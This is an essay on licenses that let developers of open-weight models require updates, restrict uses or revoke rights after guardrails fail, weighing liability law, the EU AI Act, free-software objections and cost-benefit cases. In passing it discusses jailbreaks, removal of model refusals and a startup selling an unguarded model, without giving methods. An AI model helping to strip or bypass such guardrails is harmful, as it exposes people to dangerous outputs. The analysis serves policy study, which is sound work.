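Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they placed the product on the market. They lose this defense if the defect comes from a missing safety update and the product was still within their control. A product is within its maker's control if the maker can supply updates, either itself or through someone else.

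Keeping the ability to update a model can therefore extend its maker's responsibility. A developer might not be liable for harm from a jailbreak that scientific knowledge at release could not have revealed. But if the developer keeps control of the model, that defense has to hold for the whole period of control, including after researchers publish the jailbreak.

It isn't clear how much an M-license would affect a developer's liability. Any developer that still publishes new versions can arguably supply updates, whatever its license, and a clause letting it require updates would make that ability harder to deny. But the directive's recitals say that a maker shouldn't be liable when an owner fails to install a safety update the maker has supplied. A developer with an M-license could publish a corrected model, require everyone to use it, and cite both in its defense if an old copy hurt someone.

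Revoking a model without offering a replacement gives the developer less protection. If a defect and a third party's conduct together cause an injury, the maker remains fully liable to the injured person. A patient could therefore still claim against a commercial developer even if the hospital had ignored the developer's order to stop using the model. The developer might then recover some of the money from the hospital, and the revocation would be useful evidence. Gagnon and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for required updates than for revocation, and strongest when the developer has a good update to offer.

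### Duties to warn and recall

Makers of ordinary products sometimes have to act after a sale. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many US courts consult, supports a duty to warn when a reasonable seller would do so. It considers whether:

- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk
- the seller can identify the users, who probably don't know about the risk
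- a warning can reach them in a form they can act on
- the risk is serious enough to justify the cost

A developer whose model people download anonymously can argue that it can't identify its users. Requiring them to register, as Gagnon and colleagues suggest, would make that argument much harder. Registration would strengthen the developer's duty to warn users, but it would also make warning them easy. US courts haven't settled whether model weights count as a product, so for now this reasoning applies product liability law only by analogy.

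The American duty to recall is much narrower. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the law requires a recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. Reserving the right to revoke a license wouldn't give a developer a duty to revoke it. But a developer that forced everyone onto a badly tested update might be liable for any resulting harm.

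EU law requires more of companies that sell to consumers. Gagnon and colleagues point to the General Product Safety Regulation, which can apply to free products and to software inside other products. It requires companies to document their risk analysis and any corrective measures. A maker that finds its product dangerous must warn consumers and, if necessary, withdraw or recall it. The regulation covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and it isn't certain that a file of weights counts as such a product, though a finished app containing the model much more clearly does.

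For a released model, a duty to warn is usually more realistic than a duty to recall. A car maker can repair a recalled car, but the developer of a released model depends on users to delete or replace their copies. A warning at least lets a hospital that uses the model for triage take the tool offline the same day, without waiting for a replacement.

### What public authorities can require

Public authorities don't need a license to act against a model, and their orders don't depend on who owns the weights. They still have to decide who is responsible for a model that many people have changed.

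#### Modifiers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, normally the company that developed it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification is significant. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. A modifier who crosses that threshold has duties only for the modification.

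Removing guardrails takes far less computing power than the threshold. Removing them from GLM-5.3 cost about $1,200, roughly 0.001% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Cost is only a rough guide to computing power, but an insurer that weakens a model's refusals by accident and a person who removes them on purpose would both fall well below the threshold. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply but has little to do with how dangerous a change is.

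Finished systems fall under different rules, which start to apply later than those for general-purpose models. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company that built the triage tool would be the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never changed the model's weights. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can also become a provider. These rules should cover the hospital's supplier, but not an anonymous person who uploads an uncensored model without a particular use in mind.

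The Act also exempts some open-source models from documentation duties if the license lets people use, change and distribute the model and the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. A small developer might lose this exemption by adopting an M-license, because it could later withdraw those freedoms. The Act doesn't address this kind of license directly.

#### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

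Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can comply with an order from the Commission by switching off a hosted model in the EU, but for a released model it can only stop offering new copies. If it released the model under Apache 2.0, it can ask people to stop using existing copies but can't require them to. An M-license would let it require them to stop, and the order would easily satisfy the license's ground of preventing liability to the licensor. Such an order is perhaps the best legal argument for reserving the power, because the developer would be responding to a public decision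 and not just its own judgment.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models accepts that developers can't easily monitor a model after releasing it. Özcan and colleagues report that the code instead encourages developers to build in guardrails before release, document the model clearly and tell downstream users about its risks.

#### American law

The US government has a voluntary safety review for AI models, but it apparently excludes released ones. Georgetown professor Mark MacCarthy argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the review should include them and that the government should ban models that fail. In response to the objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding users, he points out that most people get models from hosting platforms or run them on rented servers, which US law can reach. A ban would therefore make a model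 much less convenient to use, though WizardLM 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 both remained available elsewhere after being removed from their original pages.

The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models they trained on improperly obtained data. Gagnon and colleagues observe that nobody knows how the agency would treat a company that had already released such a model to the public.

California even requires some developers to revoke licenses. Its AI Transparency Act obliges large providers of systems that generate images, video or audio to embed hidden marks that identify the output as AI-generated. If a provider licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the marking function. Henderson and Lemley note that a provider who learns that a licensee has removed it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

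A hidden mark labels output instead of preventing it, so it isn't quite a guardrail, but people can remove it from a released model much as they can remove a guardrail. The duty to stop using the system comes from the statute, so it may hold even if copyright doesn't protect the weights. The law is hard to reconcile with permissive licenses, because a provider that released an image model under Apache 2.0 would have granted an irrevocable license that the state might then require it to revoke.

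The revocation duty also applies only to a licensee who has removed the marking function, whereas an M-license applies to everyone. A 2025 amendment postponed the law's start to August 2026. Under the same amendment, sites that offer model weights for download may not, from January 2027, knowingly make available a system that fails to mark its output as the law requires. A platform such as Hugging Face will therefore have a legal duty to act when this one safety feature is missing, even if the developer has not reserved the power to do so.

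## The argument from guardrail failure to licensor action

A developer can have the legal power to restrict a released model and still be wrong to use it. The M-license proposed by Gagnon and colleagues names guardrail failure as a ground for acting, but it takes several more steps to get from a failed guardrail to the conclusion that a hospital should give up its triage tool. The argument needs five premises:

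1. The guardrail has demonstrably failed.
2. The failure makes serious harm more likely.
3. The licensor has standing to respond, meaning that it is a suitable party to impose a restriction on these users.
4. A restriction would reduce the harm.
5. The reduction outweighs the cost to users who comply, and no milder step would do as well.

The restriction could be a forced update, a new use restriction or revocation, the three things an M-license allows. If all five premises are true, the licensor may act, and users who lose out have no good complaint against it. A duty to act is a stronger claim, which holds only if it would be wrong to leave the model alone. A shop, for example, may refund a customer who changed their mind, but it does nothing wrong if it refuses.

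### Demonstrating a failure

Every guardrail makes some mistakes. Better engineering can prevent many of them, but for some policies no guardrail can avoid them all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves when a perfect guardrail is possible.

The proof concerns a guard, a program that checks each of a model's outputs and either blocks it or lets it through. A perfect guard would block every output that a policy forbids and pass every output the policy permits. For a model that could produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can take any text and always finish with the right answer on whether the policy forbids it.

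If an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids a text, the guard can run it on each output. Conversely, suppose that someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a particular text. The guard's verdict may depend on the user's prompt as well as the output, so the person first tries prompts and random settings one after another until the model produces that text. This search always ends, because the model can produce every text. Running the guard on the prompt and the text then gives the right verdict, so the search and the guard together make an algorithm that decides the policy. Therefore, if no algorithm can decide a policy, no perfect guard for it can exist.

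A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether something violates it, but a ban on programs that delete a victim's files is not. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P in isolation and deletes the files if P finishes. The second program is harmful exactly when P finishes, so an algorithm that could determine whether any given program is harmful could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do the latter.

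For a policy like this, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, someone could make it perfect by adding a list of corrections. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many harmless texts.

This result is easy to overstate. Real models stop at some maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and a perfect guard for them exists in principle, though people may not know how to build it. The proof also doesn't measure how often people encounter the infinitely many mistakes, which could all be in texts that nobody will ever request. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and blocks harmless outputs as rarely as one likes.

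Errors alone are too weak a ground for restricting a model. If one harmful answer counted as a guardrail failure, a licensor would have grounds to revoke the license from the day of release, and requiring a failure would not limit the licensor's power. The draft M-license's requirement of "reasonably demonstrable assumptions" would not prevent this, because a single harmful answer is easy to demonstrate.

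Amer and colleagues more usefully recommend that a rule about what outputs mean or do should specify a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it covers and the kind of attacker it assumes. A developer could publish such a standard with the weights. For example, the standard could be that the model complies with at most 2% of a published set of requests about dangerous drug doses, in English and Spanish, when a user tries each request up to ten times. If the rate is 30%, the guardrail has failed by a standard that the developer chose before it knew who would use the model. Licensees can run the same test and dispute the result.

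A developer could set a lenient standard, and no developer can list every danger in advance. If someone discovers a jailbreak for a kind of request the standard doesn't cover, the licensor could instead show how much more often the jailbreak works than the techniques known at release. This test is less clear-cut, but it still requires a measurement rather than an anecdote.

### From failure to serious harm

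A guardrail can fail badly without doing much harm. When a car dealership's chatbot offered Chevrolets for a dollar, the dealer was embarrassed, but nobody had a good reason to restrict the underlying model. Gagnon and colleagues would let a licensor act to prevent harm to society, and they give discrimination, human rights issues, bodily harm and "severe quality issues" as examples. The last example is too broad for this argument because it includes models that translate terribly, and users can often see that a translation is bad and choose another model.

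For deliberate misuse, Amer and colleagues give a lower limit on the expected harm:

expected harm per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that are attacks, σ is an attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the guardrail, and λ is the least harm that such an output does. Suppose that one use in 10,000 is an attack and that each success does at least 1,000 units of harm. If a new jailbreak raises the success rate from 5% to 50%, the minimum expected harm per million uses rises from 5,000 units to 50,000. If the jailbreak instead raised the rate from 90% to 95%, the minimum would rise by only about 6%.

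Breaking a guardrail that barely worked removes little protection. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's guardrails, so a new jailbreak for that model can't make it much more dangerous. The weak guardrails may be a good reason to think Z.ai should have waited before releasing the model, but they give little reason to treat the jailbreak as a turning point. The value of λ also depends on what the model can do. The same failure matters more in a model that can write working exploits than in one that can't.

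The formula leaves out what attackers would do without the model. If they can get the same help from many other models, the failure adds little to the total harm. The premise is therefore easier to establish for a model well ahead of the alternatives than for an average one.

Guardrail failures can cause harm even when nobody intends it. If a triage tool gives patients dangerous advice because its guardrails don't work in their language, the licensor can look for evidence in incident reports and in tests of the tool. The harm is also easier to attribute to the failure than harm from deliberate misuse, since nobody was trying to cause it.

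### Whether the licensor has standing

A developer is in some ways well placed to respond to a guardrail failure because it knows how it built the guardrail, helped create the danger, and may be the only party that can publish an official fix. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) argued that developers can have legitimate reasons to control how others use their work. Their reasons include concerns about the training data, the conditions a model was designed for, and a lack of testing for bias and against attacks. Several of these researchers belong to the initiative behind RAILs, so they are defending their own approach. The lack of testing also counts partly against the developer, which could have tested more before releasing the model.

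#### The free software objection

The Free Software Foundation rejects this kind of control entirely. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, its founder, Richard Stallman, compares use restrictions to selling pens with conditions on what the buyer may write. People will use pens to write horrible things, even orders to torture a dissident, but Stallman insists that the maker must not have power over what people write.

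The ink comparison works better against a licensor that dislikes how people use its model than against one that has found a defect in it. If the ink turned out to be poisonous, the maker could reasonably warn its customers and offer a replacement, but it's much less obvious that it could forbid them to write. So even when a model is defective, the comparison supports warnings and optional updates better than compulsory measures.

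The foundation's formal definition is stricter still. It appears in *What is Free Software?*, published by the GNU Project, a free operating system project that the foundation sponsors. The definition doesn't allow a license to be revoked when the user has done nothing wrong, and under its revision notes, changing a license counts as revoking the old one. All three of the M-license's powers would fail this test, since even a forced update ends the right to run the old version. Compulsory registration, which Gagnon and colleagues suggest as a way to notify users, would also fail, because the definition requires that people can run a program without having to contact its developer.

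Guardrails are compatible with the free software definition, because a program that rejects some inputs can still be free if its users may change it and share the changed version. Stallman also accepts that developers can decide which features to build. A developer may therefore train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and any user may train it to stop refusing. The developer can influence how people use the model until it releases the weights, but has no right to control that use afterward.

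Gagnon and colleagues respond that wrongdoing is an awkward test for lawyers, who would have to read it as a breach of the license. This is a fair point about drafting, but it doesn't answer the moral objection, because a hospital that runs an unmodified model and follows the license has neither breached it nor done anything morally wrong.

In April 2026, the foundation extended its objection to RAILs. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes a post by the foundation's licensing manager, who argued that use restrictions also stop people from using a program for the common good. The manager recommended fighting injustice by other means, such as public support for tools that respect users' freedom. A summary of the post, reposted by wxie (2026) in *RAIL*, calls any license that denies users their freedom "by definition nonfree and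 unethical". Even if such licenses are nonfree by definition, it doesn't follow that restricting a dangerous model is wrong.

The foundation is right that a model under an M-license isn't free software, and a developer shouldn't advertise it as such. Its moral position is harder to accept. The GNU Project considers all nonfree arrangements equally unethical, which would make an M-licensed model as unethical as a hosted one. But a hospital with downloaded weights can keep its tool running while it argues with the developer, whereas the provider of a hosted model can cut the hospital off within hours. Most released models already fall short of the foundation's standard, because they lack the complete training data that the post says users need.

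The objection is much more convincing when the developer has promised that nobody can take the model away. Suppose the hospital chose a model partly because the developer made that promise by releasing it under Apache 2.0. The developer then has no standing to restrict its use later, however serious the failure, though it can still warn the hospital. A developer that reserved that power from the start breaks no promise by using it.

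The foundation would not accept that reserving a power makes it legitimate. The GNU Project's *Freedom or Power?* argues that the supposed freedom to choose any license for one's own software is really a form of power. That seems accurate, and it is a good reason to require more than the licensor's say-so, but not to think that using the power can never be justified.

#### Licensees who accepted the terms

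The obvious defense of an M-license is that licensees agreed to it. The M in its name and a notice at the top of the text warn them that the terms may change. Anyone who needs permanent rights can choose one of the many models released under permissive licenses.

This defense works well for a company whose lawyers read the license and judged the risk acceptable, but less well for people with fewer options. Contractor and colleagues concede that their licenses give people no direct way to refuse the terms and still benefit from the model. If one model is far better than the rest at a minority language, a health charity that works in that language may have no realistic alternative.

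Licensees also can't know what they are agreeing to when they accept an M-license, because nobody yet knows which uses the licensor will later forbid. Amer and colleagues point out that a user can similarly consent to a filter without being able to see what it excludes, and that such consent doesn't prove the excluded material was expendable.

In August 2026, Stefano Maffulli and Moming Duan had a related argument on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list about the OpenMDW license, which ends if the user sues over copyright in the model. Duan gave the hypothetical example of a user who finds their own writing in a database supplied with a model, sues over it, and loses the license. Duan objected that the user "could not have known this before accepting the license". Maffulli replied that people who sue Mozilla over copyright also lose their license to use Firefox, and asked why anyone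 would want to keep using a model they believed had infringed their rights.

Maffulli's reply is reasonable for OpenMDW, where the user decides whether to sue. But under an M-license, a stranger can trigger the change by publishing a jailbreak, and the licensee has no say in it. The licensee agrees in advance to a procedure in which the licensor acts in good faith, on stated grounds and against everyone equally. Acceptance therefore gives the licensor standing only while it follows that procedure. Acceptance gives the licensor no standing against the hospital if the hospital bought a finished tool and never saw the license.

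#### A danger the licensor foresaw

A developer that releases a model today knows that its guardrails will fail for somebody. Gagnon and colleagues themselves write that guardrails turn out "time and again" to be missing or easy to bypass. It seems unfair to make licensees bear the consequences of a failure that the developer expected when it released the model.

One reply is that a developer can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing its scale. Someone who released a model early in 2024 could expect specialists to strip out its refusals, but might not have expected abliteration to let hobbyists do it too. Z.ai can hardly say the same of GLM-5.3, which it released in August 2026. The best evidence of what a developer foresaw is published tests from before the release. If the developer simulated an attack and recorded the result, others can check whether what happened later was much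 worse.

Another, more basic reply is that foreseeing a danger gives a person more responsibility to deal with it. A driver who sets out knowing that the brakes are bad should still stop when they fail. The driver's knowledge affects who should pay for the damage. Likewise, a developer that foresaw the failure should bear more of the cost of the restriction, for example by helping the hospital move to another model.

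The objection still identifies a real danger. If M-licenses encourage releases that developers would otherwise consider too risky, as Gagnon and colleagues hope, those releases will be the models whose guardrails developers trust least. Developers could use the power to revoke a license later as an excuse to release a model too early, even though revocation doesn't bring back copies already distributed.

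#### Pretext

A licensor might also use a guardrail failure as an excuse. For example, a developer might give away a model and then want the business of a company that has built a profitable legal service on it. The developer could announce that the model's guardrails against bad legal advice are inadequate and forbid using the model for legal services.

Gagnon and colleagues anticipate that a licensor might abuse an M-license. They say a licensor may not use one to demand royalties, shut out a competitor or retaliate against someone who is suing it. They say the original license of React, a software library from Facebook, allowed such retaliation. Any change must also apply to all similar licensees. But this gives a company little protection if it is the only one using the model for legal work, because a general ban on legal work would affect no one else. Documenting the reasons for a change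 would help, but Gagnon and colleagues say only that a licensor "can choose" to do so.

A licensor with a hidden motive can also count on finding some error to cite, which is another reason to define at release what counts as failure. Gomes warns of a similar danger with safety controls built into computer chips, which people could use against commercial rivals or legitimate research.

Outsiders have reason to suspect that guardrail failure is a pretext if the licensor forbids using the free weights for legal work but sells the same model to law firms. The suspicion may be unfair, since a hosted version can have filters and monitoring that the downloaded copies lack. The licensor should then be able to show how much those additions help.

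A licensor's selfish motive doesn't make an otherwise justified restriction wrong. A client who would have received dangerously bad legal advice benefits from a ban, whatever the licensor hoped to gain. But a selfish motive is a good reason to distrust the licensor's own evidence and ask someone independent to repeat the tests.

### Whether a restriction would reduce the harm

People who deliberately misuse a model have little reason to obey its license. Stallman considers use restrictions ineffective and gives the example of a ban on using software for torture. Developers enforce licenses through the state's courts, and a state that practices torture will ignore the license and get any lawsuit dismissed.

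Contractor and colleagues reply that companies have lawyers review the terms of the software they use, especially for high-risk AI systems. They expect most companies to comply to avoid a lawsuit. They admit that an independent developer may be unable to enforce its terms against a large corporation that ignores them.

Both sides are probably right about the people they have in mind. A license won't deter a fraudster, but a hospital will probably comply with it. A restriction should therefore do much more to prevent accidents than crimes. There is little direct evidence either way. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* calls for more research into whether use restrictions work, and notes that public bodies have begun to encourage them anyway. PEReN, a French government center of expertise on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose license "does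 not allow unethical usage".

Some businesses that supply misusers may be easier to reach than the misusers themselves. For example, a startup in Palo Alto that sells access to GLM-5.3 without most of its guardrails can be located and presumably has legal counsel. If Z.ai had released the model under an M-license, it could have forbidden everyone to offer unguarded versions as a service. Customers who don't own powerful hardware would then have found the unguarded model harder to use. But some of those customers are security testers with honest purposes, and the restriction would have affected them too.

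A restriction must also reach people before they can obey it, and notices tend to get lost after a few rounds of copying.

#### Displacement

People who give up a model usually replace it. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people toward unauthorized tools, foreign providers and other unmonitored options. The total risk might then fall only a little, and it would be harder to see.

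Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before the US government shut it down. These cases are good evidence that people get around restrictions, but they don't show that the restrictions made things worse overall, because they don't include how many people complied. They also concern workplace bans and export controls. A license is easier to ignore than either, so some users might not bother to switch.

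Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, particularly with extreme capabilities, but argues that displacement may cancel the gain if people have no good alternative. For a licensor, this counts most heavily against revocation. If a developer revokes the model behind a triage tool, some nurses may start typing patients' symptoms into whatever chatbot is on their phones. A forced update leaves them with a working tool, so fewer people will probably look for a substitute, provided the new version is about as useful as the old one.

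### Comparing harm avoided with value lost

A restriction that prevents some harm can still do more damage than good. The outcome depends heavily on who causes the harm, as an invented example shows. The example uses the same unit for harm and value, and that unit can stand for any amount.

Suppose that 10 people misuse a model and each causes 100 units of harm. The licensor revokes the license, and 10% of them obey. One person stops, which prevents 100 units of harm. Meanwhile, 1,000 people use the model legitimately, and each would lose 1 unit of value by giving it up. These users are more law-abiding, so 90% obey, and together they lose 900 units of value, nine times the harm prevented.

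Now suppose there are no misusers, but each of the 1,000 legitimate deployments causes 3 units of accidental harm because the guardrail doesn't work. If 90% again obey the revocation, it prevents 2,700 units of harm and loses the same 900 units of value, so the benefit is three times the loss.

The misuse case could still favor revocation if the one misuser who stops would otherwise have caused more than 900 units of harm. The harm might easily exceed that if the model could help someone kill thousands of people. But a person planning mass murder is even less likely to obey a license than an ordinary fraudster, so a 10% compliance rate would probably be far too high.

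In the accident case, the rate of obedience doesn't change the ratio of harm avoided to value lost, because the same people are responsible for both. If only 30% of the legitimate users obeyed, the revocation would avoid 900 units of harm and eliminate 300 units of value, the same ratio as if they all obeyed. Poor communication therefore makes this kind of restriction less effective, but doesn't make a good restriction harmful overall.

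Other assumptions can change the answer. The table starts with the two basic cases and then varies the accident case.

| Situation | Harm avoided | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 misusers cause 100 units each and 10% obey, as do 90% of 1,000 legitimate users | 100 | 900 |
| 1,000 legitimate deployments cause 3 units each by accident and 90% obey | 2,700 | 900 |
| The same, but each replacement tool causes 2 units of harm | 900 | 900 |
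| The same as the basic accident case, but each user loses 4 units of value | 2,700 | 3,600 |
| 100 deployments cause all the accidental harm, 30 units each, and the restriction covers only those | 2,700 | 90 |

Displacement can remove the whole benefit. If people who give up the model switch to something that causes 2 units of harm instead of 3, each switch avoids only 1 unit, which equals the value lost.

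The loss to each user can also be larger than it seems. Amer and colleagues warn that withholding something can be harmful, since people may have needed it to notice or fix a danger. Their examples are a research tool that withholds an idea needed to find a remedy, and a security tool that excludes an unfamiliar way of spotting a vulnerability. They are writing about guardrails, but the warning applies equally to restrictions on a whole model. A remote clinic with no doctor on duty may catch more heart attacks with a flawed triage tool than with none. If most users are in that position, revocation does more harm than it prevents.

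The last row shows why doing more good than harm isn't enough to justify a restriction. Revoking the whole license passes that test in the basic accident case. But if 100 hospitals cause all the harm, the milder step of banning medical use prevents just as much of it without affecting the other 900 users, so revoking the whole license would be unjustified.

Steps that prevent different amounts of harm are harder to compare. Suppose that in the basic accident case the developer issues a warning and offers a free filter that prevents all the accidental harm wherever it is installed. If 70% of users install it, at a burden of 0.1 units each, this avoids 2,100 units of harm and imposes a total burden of 70, for a net gain of 2,030. The net gain from revocation was 1,800, so the milder step is better overall even though it leaves 600 more units of harm.

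However, that extra harm may fall on patients, who had no say in the choice of model, while the savings go to businesses. If harm to patients counts double, the conclusion reverses, because revocation then has a net gain of 4,500 and the warning 4,130. Arithmetic can't determine how to weigh one group against the other, so a licensor that relies on such a comparison should state its weights, so that people who disagree can see how much the result depends on them.

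An M-license burdens users even if the licensor never restricts anything. Stallman predicts that if use restrictions became common, people would have to check hundreds of components before every task, and most would give up and use proprietary software. An M-license makes this worse because the permitted uses can change after someone has checked. This burden is a reason not to adopt an M-license. Once a developer has adopted one, users have already borne much of the burden, so it matters less when deciding how to respond to a particular failure.

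### When permission becomes a duty

A licensor that is entitled to restrict a model isn't always obliged to. A student might have published a small model as a hobby three years ago and since moved on. If the model's guardrails fail, the student may be entitled to forbid certain uses, but expecting them to run a safety campaign would be very demanding. It is more reasonable to expect this of a company that still earns money from the attention its model attracts.

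The case for a duty to act is strongest when the developer knows about a serious danger, helped to cause it, can reduce it with modest effort or sacrifice, and is better placed to do so than anyone else. For example, a developer might learn that its model gives patients at clinics dangerous advice about drug doses, and already have a corrected version that works equally well. If it has reserved the power to require the update, it seems to have no excuse for doing nothing. But if it can only revoke the license and the clinics have no substitute, revocation may not even be permissible.

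A duty to warn arises more easily than a duty to modify or restrict a model's use. A warning takes nothing away from users, so the developer doesn't need authority over them, and it doesn't break a promise by telling them the truth. A developer that released a model under the MIT license can have a duty to warn people of a danger even if it has no power to make them respond. It needs to be careful about how much detail it gives, because attackers could use a full description of a jailbreak.

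Amer and colleagues argue that nobody can escape responsibility by promising a perfect guardrail or by pointing out that perfect guardrails are impossible. They want the people who oversee a system to have the information, time and authority to revise or suspend it. An M-license provides only the authority. The developer of a released model can't see how people are using it, so it may have the power to stop a harmful use it doesn't know about. A developer that reserves this power should at least give people somewhere to report problems and have someone read the reports.

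## Matching the response to the failure

A licensor with good grounds to act still has to decide what to do, whom to affect, how much evidence to gather and how long to give people. A triage tool that gives dangerous advice in one language and a company that sells an uncensored model need different responses. The M-license puts four limits on how a licensor uses its powers, and they suit some failures much better than others.

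### The four limits

Gagnon and colleagues attach these conditions to any change under an M-license:

- The licensor must apply the change uniformly, without singling out a person, company or group.
- It must act in good faith, to avoid liability or harm to society and not, for example, to start charging for a popular use.
- Anyone who distributes the model must pass the change on to the people they supply.
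- Licensees should get a period to comply, in which they can make the change or switch to another model.

A revocation must cover everybody, but a new restriction need only cover all "similarly-situated licensees". A restriction must also be clear enough for users to apply. Gagnon and colleagues reject a ban on "evil purposes" as too subjective, and they don't let a licensor dictate the technical environment in which people run the model.

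The draft license text sets no such period, so a licensor that copied it could tell all licensees to stop immediately, and they could object only that the licensor wasn't acting in good faith.

#### The gait-analysis example

Gagnon and colleagues illustrate the limits with their model for preventing workplace accidents, which can analyze how a person walks. Its developer releases it under an M-license with no use restrictions.

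The developer then learns that people are using the model for mass surveillance and bans that use for everyone, without naming an offender. It also learns that employers are using gait analysis to decide which workers need a break, and that the model significantly disadvantages women. In response, it bans gait analysis and offers services or software to address the bias. Licensees get 30 days to comply, as they would if the developer revoked the license.

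The surveillance ban is well chosen because it does not affect accident prevention. The response to the bias seems too broad, because even a warehouse that uses gait analysis only to find slippery floors would lose it. A ban on using gait analysis to schedule breaks would have dealt with the problem.

A flat 30 days also fits badly with the paper's own rule that the period should reflect both how serious the problem is and how hard the change is. These can conflict, since a hospital may have a dangerous model that takes months to replace. The licensor could require the dangerous use to stop immediately and set a later deadline for replacing the model.

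### Comparing the responses

A licensor can warn people, offer or require an update, restrict a use, or revoke the license. These responses differ in how much they burden careful users and in how easily the licensor can correct a mistake.

| Response | Cost to careful users | If the licensor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Time to read it and test the model | It can publish a correction, but can't take back details that help attackers |
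| Offered update | Retesting, for those who install it | Users can return to the old version if they kept it |
| Required update | Retesting, and repeating any fine-tuning | It can allow the old version again, but users have already paid for the change |
| New use restriction | Loss of one use | It can lift the restriction, but some services may have closed |
| Revocation | Loss of the model | It can grant a new license, but many users will have moved to other models |

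Lifting a restriction is difficult because the notice lifting it has to pass through the same chain of copies as the notice that imposed it. People who never heard of the restriction will have carried on as before, so a mistaken restriction mostly hurts the people who obeyed it, some of whom may never learn that it has ended.

The more a response costs, the more evidence the licensor should have. Suppose there is a probability p that a reported failure is real. Acting costs users C either way, and prevents harm B only if the failure is real. Acting is then better than doing nothing if:

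p × B > C, or p > C / B

In the invented example of 1,000 deployments that cause accidental harm, revocation prevented 2,700 units of harm and caused users 900. A warning with a free filter prevented 2,100 and caused 70. The warning is worthwhile if the failure is more than about 3% likely to be real. Revocation requires a probability above 33%, and even then a warning may be the better choice.

The draft M-license doesn't make this distinction. It sets the same standard of proof for all three powers, so a licensor needs no more evidence to revoke a license than to require a small update.

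### Refusals that weaken during fine-tuning

Suppose a model's refusals weaken when businesses fine-tune it on ordinary data, and this has happened in several hundred deployments. The licensor's best response is to warn the licensees and offer a patch. They didn't want weaker guardrails, so many will probably fix the problem once they know about it. They can also test their own derivatives, which the licensor usually can't see.

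The licensor has little reason to delay the warning, since attackers would learn almost nothing new from it. The warning should list the affected versions and the training settings that do the most damage. It should also include test requests and the original model's results, so that licensees can compare their own. Chae and colleagues have drafted a template for a "safety card", a standard safety document that developers would publish with a model. The template recommends that anyone who fine-tunes the model recheck at least the main safety scenarios, even after a minor change, and state which parts of the original card still hold.

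A required update is harder to justify. It would apply to every licensee, including those whose derivatives still refuse dangerous requests, and the patch that Han and Takahashi tested made some derivatives worse. Requiring it would add pressure only on people who take the license seriously, many of whom would have responded to the warning.

If tests show that weakened derivatives give dangerous medical advice, the licensor could restrict only medical use. Ideally, it would exempt any derivative that passes a published test, but the draft license may not allow a restriction that depends on a test result.

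### One company that sells an unguarded version

Suppose a company removes a model's guardrails and sells access to the result, as a startup in Palo Alto does with GLM-5.3. Under an M-license, the licensor can't take the obvious step of ending only that company's license, because it can revoke the license only for all licensees at once. Hospitals and insurers would lose the model because of another company's actions, while that company could switch to an altered version of another model.

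The licensor could instead forbid everyone to sell access to unguarded versions. This rule would be uniform even if it affected only one company. But it would burden honest security testers, and it would work slowly, because the company would breach the license only if it kept selling access after the compliance period ended. Gagnon and colleagues want enforcement to be uniform as well. If the licensor sued this company but ignored hobbyists doing the same thing on a small scale, the company could complain that the licensor had singled it out.

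An ordinary breach clause suits this case much better. Chae and colleagues have redrafted the Apache license so that the licensor may immediately terminate the rights of a licensee who materially breaches an attached use policy. They attach Meta's policy for Llama 4, which forbids intentionally removing safety measures. The company would have broken that rule on its first day, and the licensor could have ended its rights without anyone else losing theirs. A licensor could put both clauses in one license, using the breach clause for a licensee's misconduct and the M-license clause for a defect in the model.

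Immediate termination is still harsh if the licensor has misunderstood the facts. Here the evidence is easy to find because the company advertises what it sells, but the company may have replaced the refusals with other controls, such as checking who its customers are. A few days' notice would let it explain this and would do little harm to anyone.

The company may also ignore the termination. Tse and colleagues describe hosting platforms and downstream deployers as the main points of control left once a developer no longer controls access. Gomes similarly looks to the product liability of businesses that deploy modified models, which doesn't depend on the license.

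### A guardrail that fails in an untested language

Suppose a model refuses dangerous health questions in English but often answers them in Swahili, which its developer never tested. The developer should warn people straight away that the guardrail may fail in Swahili. If tests confirm the problem, it should forbid using the model for health advice in Swahili until it fixes the problem.

A ban on all use in Swahili would be simpler to write but much too broad. Tse and colleagues list adaptation to languages with little training data as a benefit of released models, because companies with hosted models may not prioritize those languages. Swahili speakers could lose a good translation or tutoring app and have nothing comparable to replace it.

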